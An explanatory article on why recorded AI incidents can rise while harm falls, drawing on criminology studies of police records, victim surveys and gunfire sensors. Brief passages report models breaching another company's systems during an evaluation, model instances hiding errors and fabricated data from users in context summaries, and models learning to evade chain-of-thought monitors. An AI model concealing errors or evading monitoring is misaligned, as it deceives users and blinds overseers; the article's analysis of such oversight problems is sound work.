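# Measuring whether AI lab safety policies work when incident reporting shifts with them

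## Why can recorded incidents rise while harm falls?

A safety policy is a rule or programme that an AI developer adopts to reduce harm from its models. Some are usage rules, which forbid certain requests, and some are technical safeguards, such as a filter on a model's answers. The most ambitious are frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a developer sets out how it will evaluate, monitor and control its most advanced systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Much of a framework consists of if-then commitments. For instance, if tests find that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must tighten security and monitoring. It is unclear how much harm safety policies prevent. The report calls the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain, partly because outsiders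 have little public information, and no standard audit, to check even whether companies follow them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets developers design their own risk practices and empowers public bodies to verify companies' claims about them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy.

The natural test is to count incidents before the policy and after it. That test often fails, because a policy that changes what happens also tends to change what people notice and write down. A developer that forbids a kind of misuse will often start monitoring for it, give staff a form for reporting it and write a definition of it, all at about the same time. The count then depends on three things at once:

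recorded incidents = exposure × true rate × capture probability

Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could occur, such as chatbot sessions or, in a hospital, patient-days. The true rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. Exposure times the true rate gives the true incidence, which is the number of incidents that occur, whether or not anyone notices them. Capture probability is the chance that an incident ends up in the record. For that to happen, a person or system must detect it, someone must report it, and whoever keeps the log must enter it.

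In an invented example with realistic numbers, a developer's users open one million sessions a year, both before and after a new policy. Before the policy, there are 2 incidents per 1,000 sessions, or 2,000 a year, and the developer records 30% of them, or 600. The policy lowers the rate to 1.2 per 1,000 sessions, or 1,200 incidents a year, but it also improves monitoring, so the developer now records 80% of them, or 960. Recorded incidents rise by 60% even though harm falls by 40%.

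The same change can be written as a product of ratios, each of them the value after the policy divided by the value before:

1 (exposure) × 0.6 (true rate) × 2.67 (capture probability) = 1.6 (recorded incidents)

If a policy cuts true incidents to 0.6 of their previous number, recorded incidents will still rise whenever the capture probability grows by a factor of more than 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. From a starting point of 30%, any capture probability above 50% is enough. Recorded incidents can also fall while harm rises. If true incidents increase from 1,200 to 2,000 while monitoring deteriorates and the capture probability drops from 80% to 30%, recorded incidents fall from 960 to 600. The developer could then announce a 37.5% improvement even though harm rose by two-thirds that year.

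Someone who sees only the log, with its 600 entries and then its 960, has no way to choose between histories like these:

| Capture before | Capture after | True incidents before | True incidents after | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 2,000 | 3,200 | up 60% |
| 30% | 48% | 2,000 | 2,000 | none |
| 30% | 80% | 2,000 | 1,200 | down 40% |

Capture probability can rise from 30% to 80% without a dramatic change at any single step, because it is the product of the probabilities at several steps. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between an incident and a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record of it must survive, that record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. Biases and improvements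 at these stages both multiply. If each filter lets through about 82% of the incidents that reach it, about 30% end up in the database. If each lets through a little over 96%, about 80% do.

Capture probability is also an average over different kinds of incident, so it can change when the mix of incidents does. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, acute and dramatic harms to vocal, English-speaking victims are among the most likely to enter a database. Suppose the 2,000 incidents in the example consist of 1,000 conspicuous ones and 1,000 subtle ones, and the developer captures half of the conspicuous ones and a tenth of the subtle ones. The log again holds 600. If a policy then prevents 800 of the conspicuous incidents and none of the subtle ones, 1,200 incidents remain and the log holds only 200. Incidents have fallen by 40% and log entries by two-thirds,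 even though the monitoring hasn't changed.

The identity covers only genuine incidents. Any false alarms in the log add another term, which can grow when a developer installs a more sensitive detector.

### The new broom

Social scientists faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), the psychologist Donald Campbell asked how a government could learn whether a reform had worked when the whole population had received it and the only comparison was with the record of earlier years. He listed nine threats to internal validity, or rival explanations for an apparent effect. One was instrumentation, in which a change in the measuring instrument, the observers or the scoring changes the measurements.

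Campbell's main example was a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. Traffic deaths fell from 324 to 284 in its first year, and the governor claimed that it had saved 40 lives. Campbell doubted the size of the claim, chiefly because the crackdown followed an exceptionally bad year, and such a year is likely to be followed by a better one anyway. He thought instrumentation was unlikely to have distorted the figures, but wrote that it would have if recording practices had changed along with the crackdown.

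Orlando Wilson reformed the Chicago police's record-keeping when he reorganised the force. Campbell plotted the city's reported larcenies under $50 from 1942 to 1962, and they rose sharply with Wilson's reform. Murders and non-negligent manslaughters showed no such rise over the same years, and Campbell judged Wilson's effect on homicide negligible in either direction. Murder serves here as an anchor outcome, one so hard to hide that nearly every case is recorded. The comparison alone only suggests that better recording caused the rise in larcenies, since petty theft and murder have different causes and their true rates could have diverged. Two other facts make that explanation much stronger. Wilson had predicted the increase, and the earlier larceny figures lacked the upward trend expected in those decades, which may mean that complaints had gone unrecorded for years.

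Campbell writes that this kind of reformer, a "new broom", "is apt to reform the record keeping too". In a footnote, he relays a report of the same thing in New York City in 1965, where a proclaimed crime wave turned out to come from an unpublicised improvement in the records.

He advised administrators to keep using a somewhat faulty measure rather than lose comparability with earlier figures. He conceded that Wilson could not have followed this advice. Had the old bookkeeping stayed in place, resentful patrolmen could have made crime appear to surge under their new chief simply by recording complaints they had previously left out. The advice is even harder for an AI developer to follow, because monitoring is often part of the safeguard. When a monitor detects malicious use, the developer can cut off the user, so holding the monitor to last year's standard to keep the statistics comparable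 would allow harm that the developer could have prevented.

Campbell held that another explanation counts against a result only if it is plausible, not merely possible. This standard keeps people from citing possible changes in reporting to dismiss any figure they dislike. It is therefore useful to ask whether a given safety policy plausibly changed how incidents were counted, how it did so, and whether it raised or lowered the count.

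### How a policy alters its own figures

Recorded incidents can rise while harm falls in six main ways. The last column of the table shows the error that results from treating the change in recorded incidents as the change in harm.

| Route | What moves | Recorded incidents | The policy looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer looking | Capture probability rises | Up | Worse than it is |
| Greater willingness to report | Capture probability rises | Up | Worse than it is |
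| Changed recording rule | What counts as an incident | Up if the rule widens, down if it narrows | Worse if wider, better if narrower |
| Pressure to downgrade | Capture probability falls | Down | Better than it is |
| Concealment | Capture probability falls | Down | Better than it is |
| Changed exposure | Amount of use | Up if use grows, down if it shrinks | Worse if use grows, better if it shrinks |

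Recorded incidents can rise because people look more closely for them, as happened in the summer of 2026. OpenAI ran a security evaluation with insufficient safeguards, and its models compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Once this became known, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). Those incidents had already happened, but a chart by date of disclosure would cluster them after the Hugging Face breach, and a reader could mistake the cluster for a sudden decline in safety. Uneven scrutiny also distorts comparisons between companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations.

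People can become more willing to report incidents at the same time as the recording rule changes, meaning the definition or threshold that decides whether a detected event counts as an incident. In September 2026 OpenAI adopted a new policy for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, in which a model departs from what its developers or users intend. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Until then the company had often waited until it could gather several cases or publish them alongside a new model, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI调整安全问题披露机制* (澎湃新闻, 2026). Under the new rules any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI can publish it even if it caused no harm and fits no wider pattern. These changes should raise the number of published cases whether or not the models misbehave more often.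 OpenAI cautions against using the reports to infer how often its models become misaligned. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), NASA similarly warns that reports to its voluntary aviation system cannot be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend.

Two authorities can apply different recording rules to one event. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, but OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities of it. A European tally could therefore include a breach that a Californian tally leaves out. The brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses, which are events that could have done serious harm but did not. If lawmakers agree, the number of reports will jump on the day the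 new rule takes effect. Statisticians call such a date a break in series, because the way of counting changes and the figures before and after it are not comparable. A wider rule raises the capture probability and also changes which events count as incidents, so comparing the two periods requires applying one definition to both. Campbell also gave the example of Germany, where the divorce rate shifted markedly after the divorce law changed in 1900, though this was no reason to think that marriages had become more harmonious.

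The remaining changes in capture probability make the policy look more effective than it is. When managers judge staff by the incident count, staff have a reason to log a serious event as minor or leave it out. The temptation is stronger when the organisation under scrutiny also keeps the incident records, as is generally the case in AI. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI breakout.

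AI differs most from policing in concealment, because the model being monitored can itself hide incidents. One of OpenAI's six reports concerns the summaries a model writes to continue a long task after its working context fills up. 澎湃新闻 reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many instances of the model put instructions into these summaries to hide errors from the user, for example by not disclosing that they had made up missing historical data. OpenAI found and recorded these cases, but a policy could make similar ones harder to find. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model can learn misleading behaviour if its developer trains it to produce a harmless-looking chain of thought, the written reasoning that some monitors read. A developer that penalised whatever its monitor flagged might therefore teach the model to avoid being flagged while continuing the behaviour, leaving few incidents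 in the log.

Exposure can change for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a popular new product, but the policy can also change it. Stricter refusals may drive some users to a competitor. The developer's count then falls, though part of the harm has only moved to the competitor's product. Dividing incidents by exposure helps, provided that the policy has not distorted the measure of exposure. Campbell noticed this problem in the Connecticut figures. Officials who estimate miles driven from fuel consumed must assume a fixed number of miles per gallon, but cars go further on a gallon when driven more slowly. Suppose a driver covers 100 miles and, because of the crackdown, uses 4 gallons instead of 5. An official who still assumes 20 miles per gallon will estimate 80 miles, and deaths per mile will seem to have risen by a quarter when the real rate has not changed.

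Measuring incidents per chatbot session could mislead in the opposite direction. If the chatbot refuses a request, the user may rephrase it in new sessions until one version works. The extra sessions lower the number of incidents per session, even though the user still gets the same harmful answer.

A new policy often affects reporting in several ways at once, and the effects can cancel out. If better monitoring multiplies the share of incidents recorded by 1.5 while pressure on staff cuts it by a third, the share stays the same and recorded incidents still track actual ones. Nobody could tell this from the record alone, so a flat count after a new policy is no easier to interpret than a rising one.

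### Random error and correlated error

Every record of incidents has gaps, and most gaps do little harm to a before-and-after comparison. What matters is whether the gaps change when the policy does. With constant exposure, taking logarithms turns the product of ratios into a sum:

log (recorded ratio) = log (true-rate ratio) + log (capture ratio)

In natural logarithms, the example gives 0.47 = −0.51 + 0.98, where −0.51 is the effect of the policy and 0.98 is error. If the developer had kept capturing 30% of incidents, the error would have been zero. Recorded incidents would have fallen from 600 to 360, giving the correct ratio of 0.6 even though the developer missed 70% of incidents in both years.

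Suppose that capture varies from month to month by about 20% of its usual level, because of holidays, software faults and busy weeks, and that these swings are independent of one another and of the policy. In a comparison of the twelve months before the policy with the twelve months after, the swings largely cancel out, adding an uncertainty of about 0.2 × √(2/12), or 8%. With four years on each side, this drops to 4%. Noise of this size could easily hide a 5% fall in incidents, but not a 40% fall.

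Averaging over more months doesn't remove an error that begins with the policy. The same factor of 2.67 inflates every monthly count after the change, so a longer series only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong figure, a 60% rise. A significance test would then strongly support an increase in harm that never happened. Campbell stressed that significance tests address only one of the nine threats on his list, the ordinary instability of the figures.

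The same problem arises when the error varies with some other variable under study. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives the example of the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from media coverage and volunteers' submissions. The database receives more incidents when AI attracts more attention, which tends to happen as more people use AI. If researchers use it to estimate how incidents grow with use, part of the growth they find will come from increased reporting.

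Campbell was willing to accept less data to avoid correlated error. He gives the example of a survey to find out whether a fellowship helps its winners in later life. If the fellowship office sent the questionnaire, past winners would answer in larger numbers than unsuccessful applicants. He preferred to hire an independent agency, disguise the survey's purpose and accept an equally low response from both groups. By the same reasoning, a log that captures 30% of incidents before and after a policy is a better basis for judging the policy than one that captures 30% before and 80% after.

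## How do criminologists tell more crime from more reporting?

Police statistics can rise because there is more crime or because more of it is recorded, and an AI developer's incident log has the same problem. To separate the two, criminologists look for an independent measure, which is a second measure of the same harm, collected in a way the policy does not affect. They have used surveys of victims, anchor outcomes such as murder, and microphones that pick up gunfire. If recorded crime rises after a reform while the independent measure stays flat, better reporting is the more likely explanation.

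### Surveys of victims

In a victim survey, interviewers ask a random sample of households which crimes they have suffered over a fixed period, whether or not anyone told the police. The US National Crime Victimization Survey covers more than 50,000 households a year. One aim is to estimate how many crimes go unreported to the police, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Crime in the United States Is Measured* (2008). England and Wales have a similar survey, called the British Crime Survey until 2012. Its interviewers record a description of each incident, and specialist coders decide whether it was a crime and of what kind, so police officers have no influence on the figure.

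Both surveys also ask victims whether the police came to know of the crime. With the answers, researchers can split the capture probability into two steps:

capture probability = share of crimes reported to the police × share of reported crimes that the police record

From 1981 to 1999, police in England and Wales recorded 50% to 60% of the crimes that victims said they had reported, according to the Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018). If victims report 40% of crimes (an invented figure) and police record 55% of those, only 22% of crimes reach the statistics. The gap was far wider in India, where 3.9% of households in a 2005 survey said they had suffered a theft in the past year, but police records accounted for thefts from only 0.12%, according to *The Power of Political Voice* (2012) by Iyer, Mani and colleagues.

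Surveys also miss some crimes, including murder, because the victims can't be interviewed. The main survey in England and Wales covers people aged 16 and over in ordinary households, so it leaves out people in prisons, care homes, hostels and domestic violence shelters. It also limits how many repeated crimes against one person it counts. Under an old cap of five, a woman whose partner attacked her every week contributed five crimes a year instead of 52. Earlier research cited in *Conflicting trends in violent crime measured by police recorded crime* (Francis and Walby, 2025) found that removing that cap raised the estimate of violent crime by 60% in data from 2011/12. Some victims also don't tell interviewers about the abuse. When respondents type their answers into a computer in private, estimates of the number of domestic violence victims are two to eight times higher than in face-to-face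 interviews, though the private questions are also somewhat broader.

A crime survey, like an incident log, can miss cases and still show the right trend if the share it misses stays constant. In England and Wales, that share may have changed. Francis and Walby compared police records of violence with survey estimates for the same types of assault, counting only the surveyed assaults that victims said the police knew about. The two series should therefore have moved together unless police recording improved.

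| | 2013–14 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Assaults in police records | 551,000 | 1,293,000 |
| Assaults known to the police, survey estimate | 849,000 | 408,000 |
| Police records ÷ survey estimate | 0.65 | 3.17 |

A ratio of 0.65 can be explained by the police failing to record some of the crimes they hear about. A ratio of 3.17 can't come from better recording alone, because the police can't record more crimes than they know about. Inspectors found in 2014 that forces recorded only 67% of the violent crimes they should have. In a 2024 review, the figure for crime in general was about 92%. If the figure for violent crime also rose to 92%, better recording multiplied the count by about 1.37. The ratio grew by a factor of nearly 5, so better recording leaves a factor of about 3.6 unexplained.

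Francis and Walby put much of the blame on the survey. Its response rate held steady at around 73% until 2017–18 but had fallen to 42% by 2022–23, and the people who no longer respond may be those most likely to be victims of crime. The Office for National Statistics, which publishes the survey, maintains that quality has barely suffered, based on research that compared households that answered at the first knock with households that answered after several. Francis and Walby object that this research doesn't cover people who never answer. Their objection seems right, but falling response can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio had already reached 1.45 by 2016–17, before the response rate began to drop.

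Part of the remainder may come from how people report. In 2015 the police had to start recording crimes reported by professionals such as doctors and social workers, even if the victim didn't confirm them. Under another rule, three months of twice-weekly assaults count as one crime if the victim reports them all in a single visit, but as 26 if she calls the police after each one. A campaign that persuaded victims to call straight away could therefore multiply recorded violence, even if all of them would eventually have come forward.

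Francis and Walby estimate that there were 5.2 million violent crimes in 2022–23, compared with the survey's figure of fewer than 1 million. They started with the 2.1 million in police records and divided by 40.9%, the share of violent crimes that survey respondents said the police knew about. They did not adjust the counts of homicides and deaths caused by unlawful driving. The estimate is weak because the percentage comes from the same sample they distrust. If the true share were 60%, the total would be about 3.5 million. They call the trend uncertain.

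For a few offences, a third source can help settle such a dispute. The Tony Blair Institute notes that hospital admissions for stabbings corroborate police records of knife crime, whereas the survey detects knife crime poorly because half of it occurs in London.

### Do more police officers lead to more reporting?

For decades, researchers struggled to show that hiring police officers reduces crime. *Police numbers and crime rates* (Bradford, 2011) describes a 1996 review of 36 papers. Only ten of them found less crime where there were more police, while fifteen found more crime. One reason may be that cities hire officers because crime is rising. Another may be that when there are more officers, more of the crimes that occur are recorded. *The Relationship Between Crime Reporting and Police* (Levitt, 1998) tried to measure this second effect.

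Levitt reported his result as an elasticity, the percentage change in the reporting rate that goes with a 1% increase in police officers per resident. An elasticity of 0.1 means that 10% more officers go with about 1% more reporting. If it were zero, police numbers would not distort the statistics. He estimated it in three ways, each with a different weakness.

Levitt began with US Department of Justice victim surveys from 26 large cities, carried out between 1971 and 1975 with about 10,000 household interviews in each city. Police staffing varied widely, and Washington had five times as many officers per resident as San Diego. Levitt tested whether victims reported a larger share of crimes in cities with more officers, after controlling for the city's crime level and victims' age, sex and race. The elasticity of reporting with respect to police numbers was 0.11 for robbery, 0.09 for burglary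 and 0.15 for household theft, so 10% more officers would raise the share of household thefts reported from 26.0% to 26.4%. Only the robbery estimate was statistically significant. The estimate for car theft was slightly negative, which makes sense because owners need a police report to claim on their insurance and so report most thefts anyway.

Cities with many officers may differ from others in ways that also affect reporting. Levitt therefore used the annual national survey from 1973 to 1991, which covered more than 300,000 incidents. To protect respondents, the data gave only the size of each respondent's city, so he sorted the incidents into six groups by city size and used each group's average police staffing in each year. This let him remove fixed differences between large and small cities. The elasticities ranged from 0.12 to 0.19, but with such a crude measure of staffing, none was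 statistically significant.

Victim surveys show whether victims went to the police, but not whether an officer then recorded the crime. Levitt's last method covers both steps without a survey. He used police figures from 59 cities between 1970 and 1992 and treated murder as an anchor outcome, much as Campbell had done in Chicago.

Let P be the number of police officers per resident, M the number of murders and C the number of some other crime, such as robbery. Suppose that police numbers affect each crime at its own rate:

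log M = β₁ log P + other causes

log C = β₂ log P + other causes

If police reduce crime, β₁ and β₂ are negative. Murder is the anchor, so recorded murders equal M. Robberies enter the record with a capture probability c, which may rise with police numbers:

log c = θ log P + other causes

Here θ is the elasticity Levitt wanted. Recorded robberies are c × C, so subtracting the logarithm of murders from the logarithm of recorded robberies gives:

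log (recorded robberies ÷ recorded murders) = (θ + β₂ − β₁) log P + other causes

We can estimate only the bracket as a whole from the data. If police reduce robbery and murder by the same proportion, β₁ and β₂ cancel and the bracket equals θ. Suppose β₁ and β₂ are both −0.3 and θ is 0.12. When a city hires 10% more officers, true robberies and murders each fall by 2.8%, but recorded robberies fall by only 1.7%. The ratio of robberies to murders in the police figures rises by about 1.2%, entirely because of better reporting.

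The method depends heavily on the assumption that extra police reduce robbery and murder by equal proportions. If they deter robbery more, with β₂ at −0.5 and β₁ still at −0.3, the bracket becomes −0.08, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that reporting had deteriorated. If β₂ is −0.3 and β₁ is −0.5, the bracket becomes 0.32, nearly three times the true figure. The method therefore understates the reporting effect when police reduce the other crime more than murder and overstates it when they reduce murder more. Levitt tried to address this by using six different crimes, hoping that police would deter some of them more than murder and others less.

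Levitt's estimates were 0.44 for rape, 0.40 for burglary, 0.30 for assault, 0.11 for larceny, 0.10 for robbery and −0.01 for car theft. Those for rape, burglary and assault were statistically significant. The burglary estimate is more than four times the 0.09 he obtained from the city surveys. He suggests the difference arises because police record complaints more diligently when they have more staff. In support, he notes that victims' willingness to report had changed little since 1973, while the gap between the crimes they reported and the crimes police recorded had steadily narrowed.

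In *The Effect of Police on Crime*, Chalfin and McCrary (2013) later analyzed data from American cities between 1960 and 2010 and found that police reduce violent crime more than property crime. If that holds for murder, the ratio method overstates the reporting effect for burglary, and something other than reporting explains some of the 0.40.

Levitt also worried that politicians might hire officers in response to murders in particular. He therefore used only the changes in police numbers predicted by the timing of elections for mayor and governor, since cities tend to hire in election years. The estimates stayed broadly similar, but their standard errors grew three- to fourfold, so the check has little power. Levitt had used the same method in a 1997 paper on police and crime, where Bradford reports that Justin McCrary later found a weighting error. Once McCrary corrected it, the paper's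 main result was no longer statistically significant.

| Levitt's data | Elasticity | Steps covered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim surveys in 26 cities, 1971–75 | −0.04 to 0.15 | Reporting by victims | Cities differ in other ways |
| National victim survey, 1973–91 | 0.12 to 0.19 | Reporting by victims | Only average staffing by city size |
| Ratio of other crimes to murder in 59 cities, 1970–92 | −0.01 to 0.44 | Reporting by victims and recording by police | Police may not reduce both crimes equally |

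Of the 30 elasticities in the paper, 28 are positive, but only nine are statistically significant. The median is 0.12, so one extra officer adds 0.12 times the number of recorded crimes per officer. Levitt puts this increase at roughly five serious crimes in a typical large city, which implies about 42 recorded crimes per officer. The five crimes would have happened anyway, but they would not have been recorded without the new officer.

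The effect on an evaluation follows from a simple sum:

recorded elasticity = true elasticity + reporting elasticity

Bradford summarizes later studies, most of which use police records, as finding that 10% more officers go with about 3% less property crime, an elasticity of −0.3. If the reporting elasticity is 0.12, the true elasticity of crime is −0.42, and 10% more officers prevent nearly 4% of property crimes instead of 3%. Levitt considered this difference large enough to matter when a city weighs the cost of hiring, but too small to explain why so many earlier studies had found no benefit.

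### Violence in police records

An average across crimes can hide a much larger distortion in one of them. Bradford found good evidence that police reduce property crime and weaker evidence that they reduce violence. He thought this difference made the research more believable, because a thief may weigh the risk of arrest while a man in a pub fight does not. Vollaard and Hamed (2012), in *Why the Police Have an Effect on Violent Crime After All*, attribute the pattern to the crime statistics instead.

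Vollaard and Hamed compared 21 areas of England and Wales from 2001 to 2008 and estimated the effect of police numbers on crime twice, once using police records and once using crimes reported to the British Crime Survey. The two estimates were similar for property crime but differed for violent crime. The researchers concluded that more police reduced violence and also increased the share of it that entered police statistics. In those statistics, the increase in recording hid much of the fall in violence.

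Areas with more crime may get more police, so the researchers needed staffing differences that crime had not caused. An earlier version of the research, *The Effect of Police on Recorded Crime* (2009), modelled the government's formula for distributing police funding and used the gap between actual and predicted staffing. That gap could still reflect something about an area that also affects crime, such as local politics. But anything that changed crime itself should have shown up in both measures, so it would not easily explain why the measures diverged only for violence. The paper also attributes the distortion to how officers recorded violent incidents, not to the public's willingness to report them. If the same was true in American cities, the surveys Levitt used would have missed most of the distortion.

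The design works only if the survey misses about the same share of violence regardless of police numbers. That is easier to believe for 2001 to 2008 than for the years that followed, when response rates fell. The estimates may also be imprecise, because violence is rare and even the national sample of more than 45,000 people reported in the Home Office's *Crime in England and Wales 2009/10* averages only about 2,100 in each of 21 areas. Survey-based findings on violence vary too. A Dutch study in Bradford's review, also based on victims' answers, found that police reduced violent crime overall but had no effect on assault or on robbery with violence.

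### When recorded crimes against women rose

In 1993 an amendment to India's constitution reserved a third of the seats on local councils for women. Councils had no authority over the police, but their members could embarrass officers who ignored complaints, and women might find it easier to approach a female councillor. The states held their first elections under such rules in different years, mostly between 1991 and 2002, partly because some waited for existing councils to finish their terms. Iyer and colleagues used these differences in timing to estimate what the reform did to recorded crime in 17 states between 1985 and 2007:

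log (crimes ÷ population) = state effect + year effect + f × reform + controls

The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the year effect removes changes common to all of them. The reform variable is 0 before a state's first such election and 1 from then on, so f measures the change that came with the reform. For crimes against women, f was 0.376, a rise of 46% (e^0.376 ≈ 1.46). Recorded rapes rose by 23% and kidnappings of women by 13%.

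The 46% figure is less secure than the other two. India's crime bureau began to count several more kinds of crime against women in 1995, when five states held their first elections under the reform. The year effect corrects for this change only to the extent that the change raised the count by the same proportion in every state. The bureau counted rapes and kidnappings of women separately over a longer period, so those smaller increases are easier to trust. When Iyer and colleagues allowed each state to have its own trend, the estimated total rise fell to about 26%.

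A real increase in crime could have had two obvious causes. Inexperienced councillors might have let law and order decline, or men might have attacked women out of resentment at the reform. A general decline in order should have raised other crimes too, but with the full set of controls, kidnappings of men, property crimes, riots and fraud showed no significant change. Resentment is harder to rule out, and for this the paper uses anchor outcomes. The point estimate for murders was a fall, and its margin of error excludes a rise of more than about 6%. Suicides of women showed no significant change either, though the margin of error leaves room for a rise of roughly 20%. Neither result rules out an increase in harassment or non-fatal beatings.

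For those offences the paper uses a victim survey from Rajasthan in 2007 and 2008. By then every council had reserved seats for women, so the paper compares villages where the post of council head was reserved for a woman with villages where it was not. The share of women who said they had been victims of any crime was 0.19 percentage points higher in villages with a reserved post, which was within the margin of error. Women there, but not men, were more willing to report a hypothetical crime to the police. These results are good evidence against a violent backlash to female council heads, but weaker evidence about the wider reform, because the survey has no figures from before women joined the councils.

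Police behaviour also fits the reporting explanation. Arrests for crimes against women rose by about 30%, and magistrates upheld roughly the same share of charges as before. If officers had just started recording flimsy complaints, that share would probably have dropped. Police also had plenty of room to improve their recording. In an experiment with decoy victims, they registered 53% of domestic violence complaints, compared with 92% of break-ins.

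Iyer and colleagues also fitted a curve to the years after the reform, which implies that recorded crimes against women would begin to fall after about nine and a half years. That estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve, but a delay is plausible because victims can respond to a reform immediately, while offenders are deterred only once they notice that the police now act. An evaluation that ended after two or three years would have shown only the surge in recorded crimes.

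*When Women Win*, a study of elections to the US House of Representatives from 1970 to 2017, avoids much of the problem by using killings of women as a main outcome. In close races between a man and a woman, these killings fell when the woman won, and the study attributes the fall mainly to more responsive policing.

### Female police officers

Miller and Segal (2019), in *Do Female Officers Improve Law Enforcement Quality?*, used victim survey data from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, when American police forces were hiring many more women. As the share of female officers in an area grew, victims reported a higher proportion of violent crimes against women, especially domestic violence. Victims said in the survey whether they had reported each crime, so Miller and Segal could calculate the reporting rate directly instead of inferring it from the number of recorded crimes.

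Reporting of violent crimes against men did not change, which is evidence against a general rise in trust in the police. Forces that hired more women might have served areas where attitudes to domestic violence were already changing, so Miller and Segal also looked only at hiring that affirmative action plans had imposed on police forces after discrimination cases. They found the same pattern. Harm seems to have fallen even as reporting rose. Killings by intimate partners declined, and repeated domestic violence fell by about 10% after a 10% increase in female officers, according to the University of Virginia. The killings are the more convincing evidence, because a victim who won't tell the police about an attack may not tell an interviewer either.

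Two more recent studies isolate what happens after someone calls the police. Dispatchers send whichever patrol is available, so chance largely decides whether a female officer attends. *Female Officers and the Discovery of Domestic Violence* (Chen, 2023) found that in Milwaukee, having a female officer present made officers 10% more likely to discover domestic violence in a physical abuse incident. In Seattle, Ponce de Leon found that teams with at least one woman were more likely to record a domestic violence call as a crime. Both kinds of team attended similar incidents on average, so a difference in the violence itself cannot explain the result. But random dispatch can't show whether the extra cases were violence that all-male teams would have missed or quarrels that mixed teams classified too severely. Victims in Seattle suffered less violence in the short run after a mixed team attended,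 which favours the first explanation.

### Microphones in place of witnesses

Acoustic sensors can detect gunfire without a report from a victim or witness. Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac (2018), in *Keep the Kids Inside?*, used this to study the juvenile curfew in Washington. On weeknights, the curfew for people under 17 began at midnight in July and August and at 11 p.m. the rest of the year, so each September it began to cover the hour before midnight. A sensor network called ShotSpotter recorded gunshots in parts of the city under both schedules.

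According to the sensors, the earlier curfew increased gunfire in that hour by 150%, but emergency calls suggested that it had reduced gun violence. A curfew removes potential offenders from the street, but it also removes bystanders, whose presence might discourage a shooting and who might call the police after one. An evaluation based on calls would have judged the policy a success because fewer bystanders were there to report gunfire, even though their absence also made shootings more likely.

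The sensors detect gunshots without anyone reporting them, so the curfew could not change their count by changing people's willingness to call. Other changes at that time of year are harder to rule out, because school also starts in September. Carr and Doleac relied on the abrupt change in a single hour, which a gradual seasonal shift would not produce. The sensors also make mistakes, such as confusing fireworks with gunfire, and they cover only the neighbourhoods where the city installed them. False alarms would distort the comparison only if their number changed along with the curfew. The return to a midnight curfew on 1 July is a much poorer test because it carries that risk, coming three days before the Independence Day fireworks.

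## How can one tell when recording changes because people are judged by the record?

Unlike most victims and witnesses, the officers who write crime reports often have a stake in the crime figures, because chiefs, mayors and voters judge them by those figures. Campbell predicted that once officials used records to measure success, record-keeping would change for political reasons. Seidman and Couzens (1974), in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, looked for such a change in Washington, D.C.

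During his 1968 presidential campaign, Richard Nixon proposed making Washington a national laboratory for crime control. The city's police force grew from 2,958 officers in mid-1968 to 5,100 by September 1970, and the city installed brighter street lights and expanded drug treatment. Washington's total on the FBI's Crime Index, an unweighted total of seven serious offences, fell from 62,229 in 1969 to 59,311 in 1970. In the first half of 1971 it was 17% lower than a year earlier.

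### The fifty-dollar line

Seidman and Couzens divide the making of a crime statistic into seven stages:

1. An event occurs that someone could interpret as a crime.
2. The victim or another person notices it.
3. That person tells the police.
4. The police decide whether it was a crime and how to describe it.
5. Sometimes a superior reviews the description.
6. The police choose one of the FBI's categories.
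7. The authorities publish the figures.

Ideally, only changes at stage 1 would move the published total. But the police control stages 4 to 6, and the FBI's definition of theft gave them an easy way to lower the Index. A theft counted only if the property was worth $50 or more, and the officer had to estimate the value of property that was already gone. To keep a burglary out of the Index, an officer had to ignore the break-in and also undervalue the goods. Robbery was harder to downgrade because the victim had been present and could object.

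Recorded thefts of $50 or more fell from 11,508 in 1969 to 9,414 in 1970, which accounts for 72% of the fall in the whole Index. Some of the improvement may still have been real, since murders also fell, from 287 to 221, but one year's change in murders is weak evidence about theft.

Patrick Collins, a reporter for the *Washington Daily News*, found thefts that the police had valued at about $49. Insurers had paid some of these victims several hundred dollars more than that. The police answered that valuation had always been imprecise, and a constant rate of error would indeed leave the trend intact. Seidman and Couzens therefore asked whether undervaluation had increased.

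They chose August 1969 as the dividing date, when Jerry Wilson (not the Orlando Wilson who reformed Chicago's records) became Washington's chief of police. He reportedly threatened to replace commanders who could not reduce crime in their areas. Inflation should slowly raise the share of thefts worth $50 or more, as a $48 radio becomes a $52 one, and in large American cities that share did generally rise during the 1960s. Washington's share followed this pattern until 1969, then dropped sharply in 1970.

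To test the break, Seidman and Couzens took seasonally adjusted monthly figures and fitted a straight line to the months before and after Wilson's appointment:

thefts under $50 = A + B × thefts of $50 or more + error

| Period | A | B | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1967 to August 1969 | 422 | 1.24 | 81% |
| September 1969 to June 1971 | 1,584 | 0.31 | 9% |
| All 48 months, one line | 769 | 1.04 | 31% |

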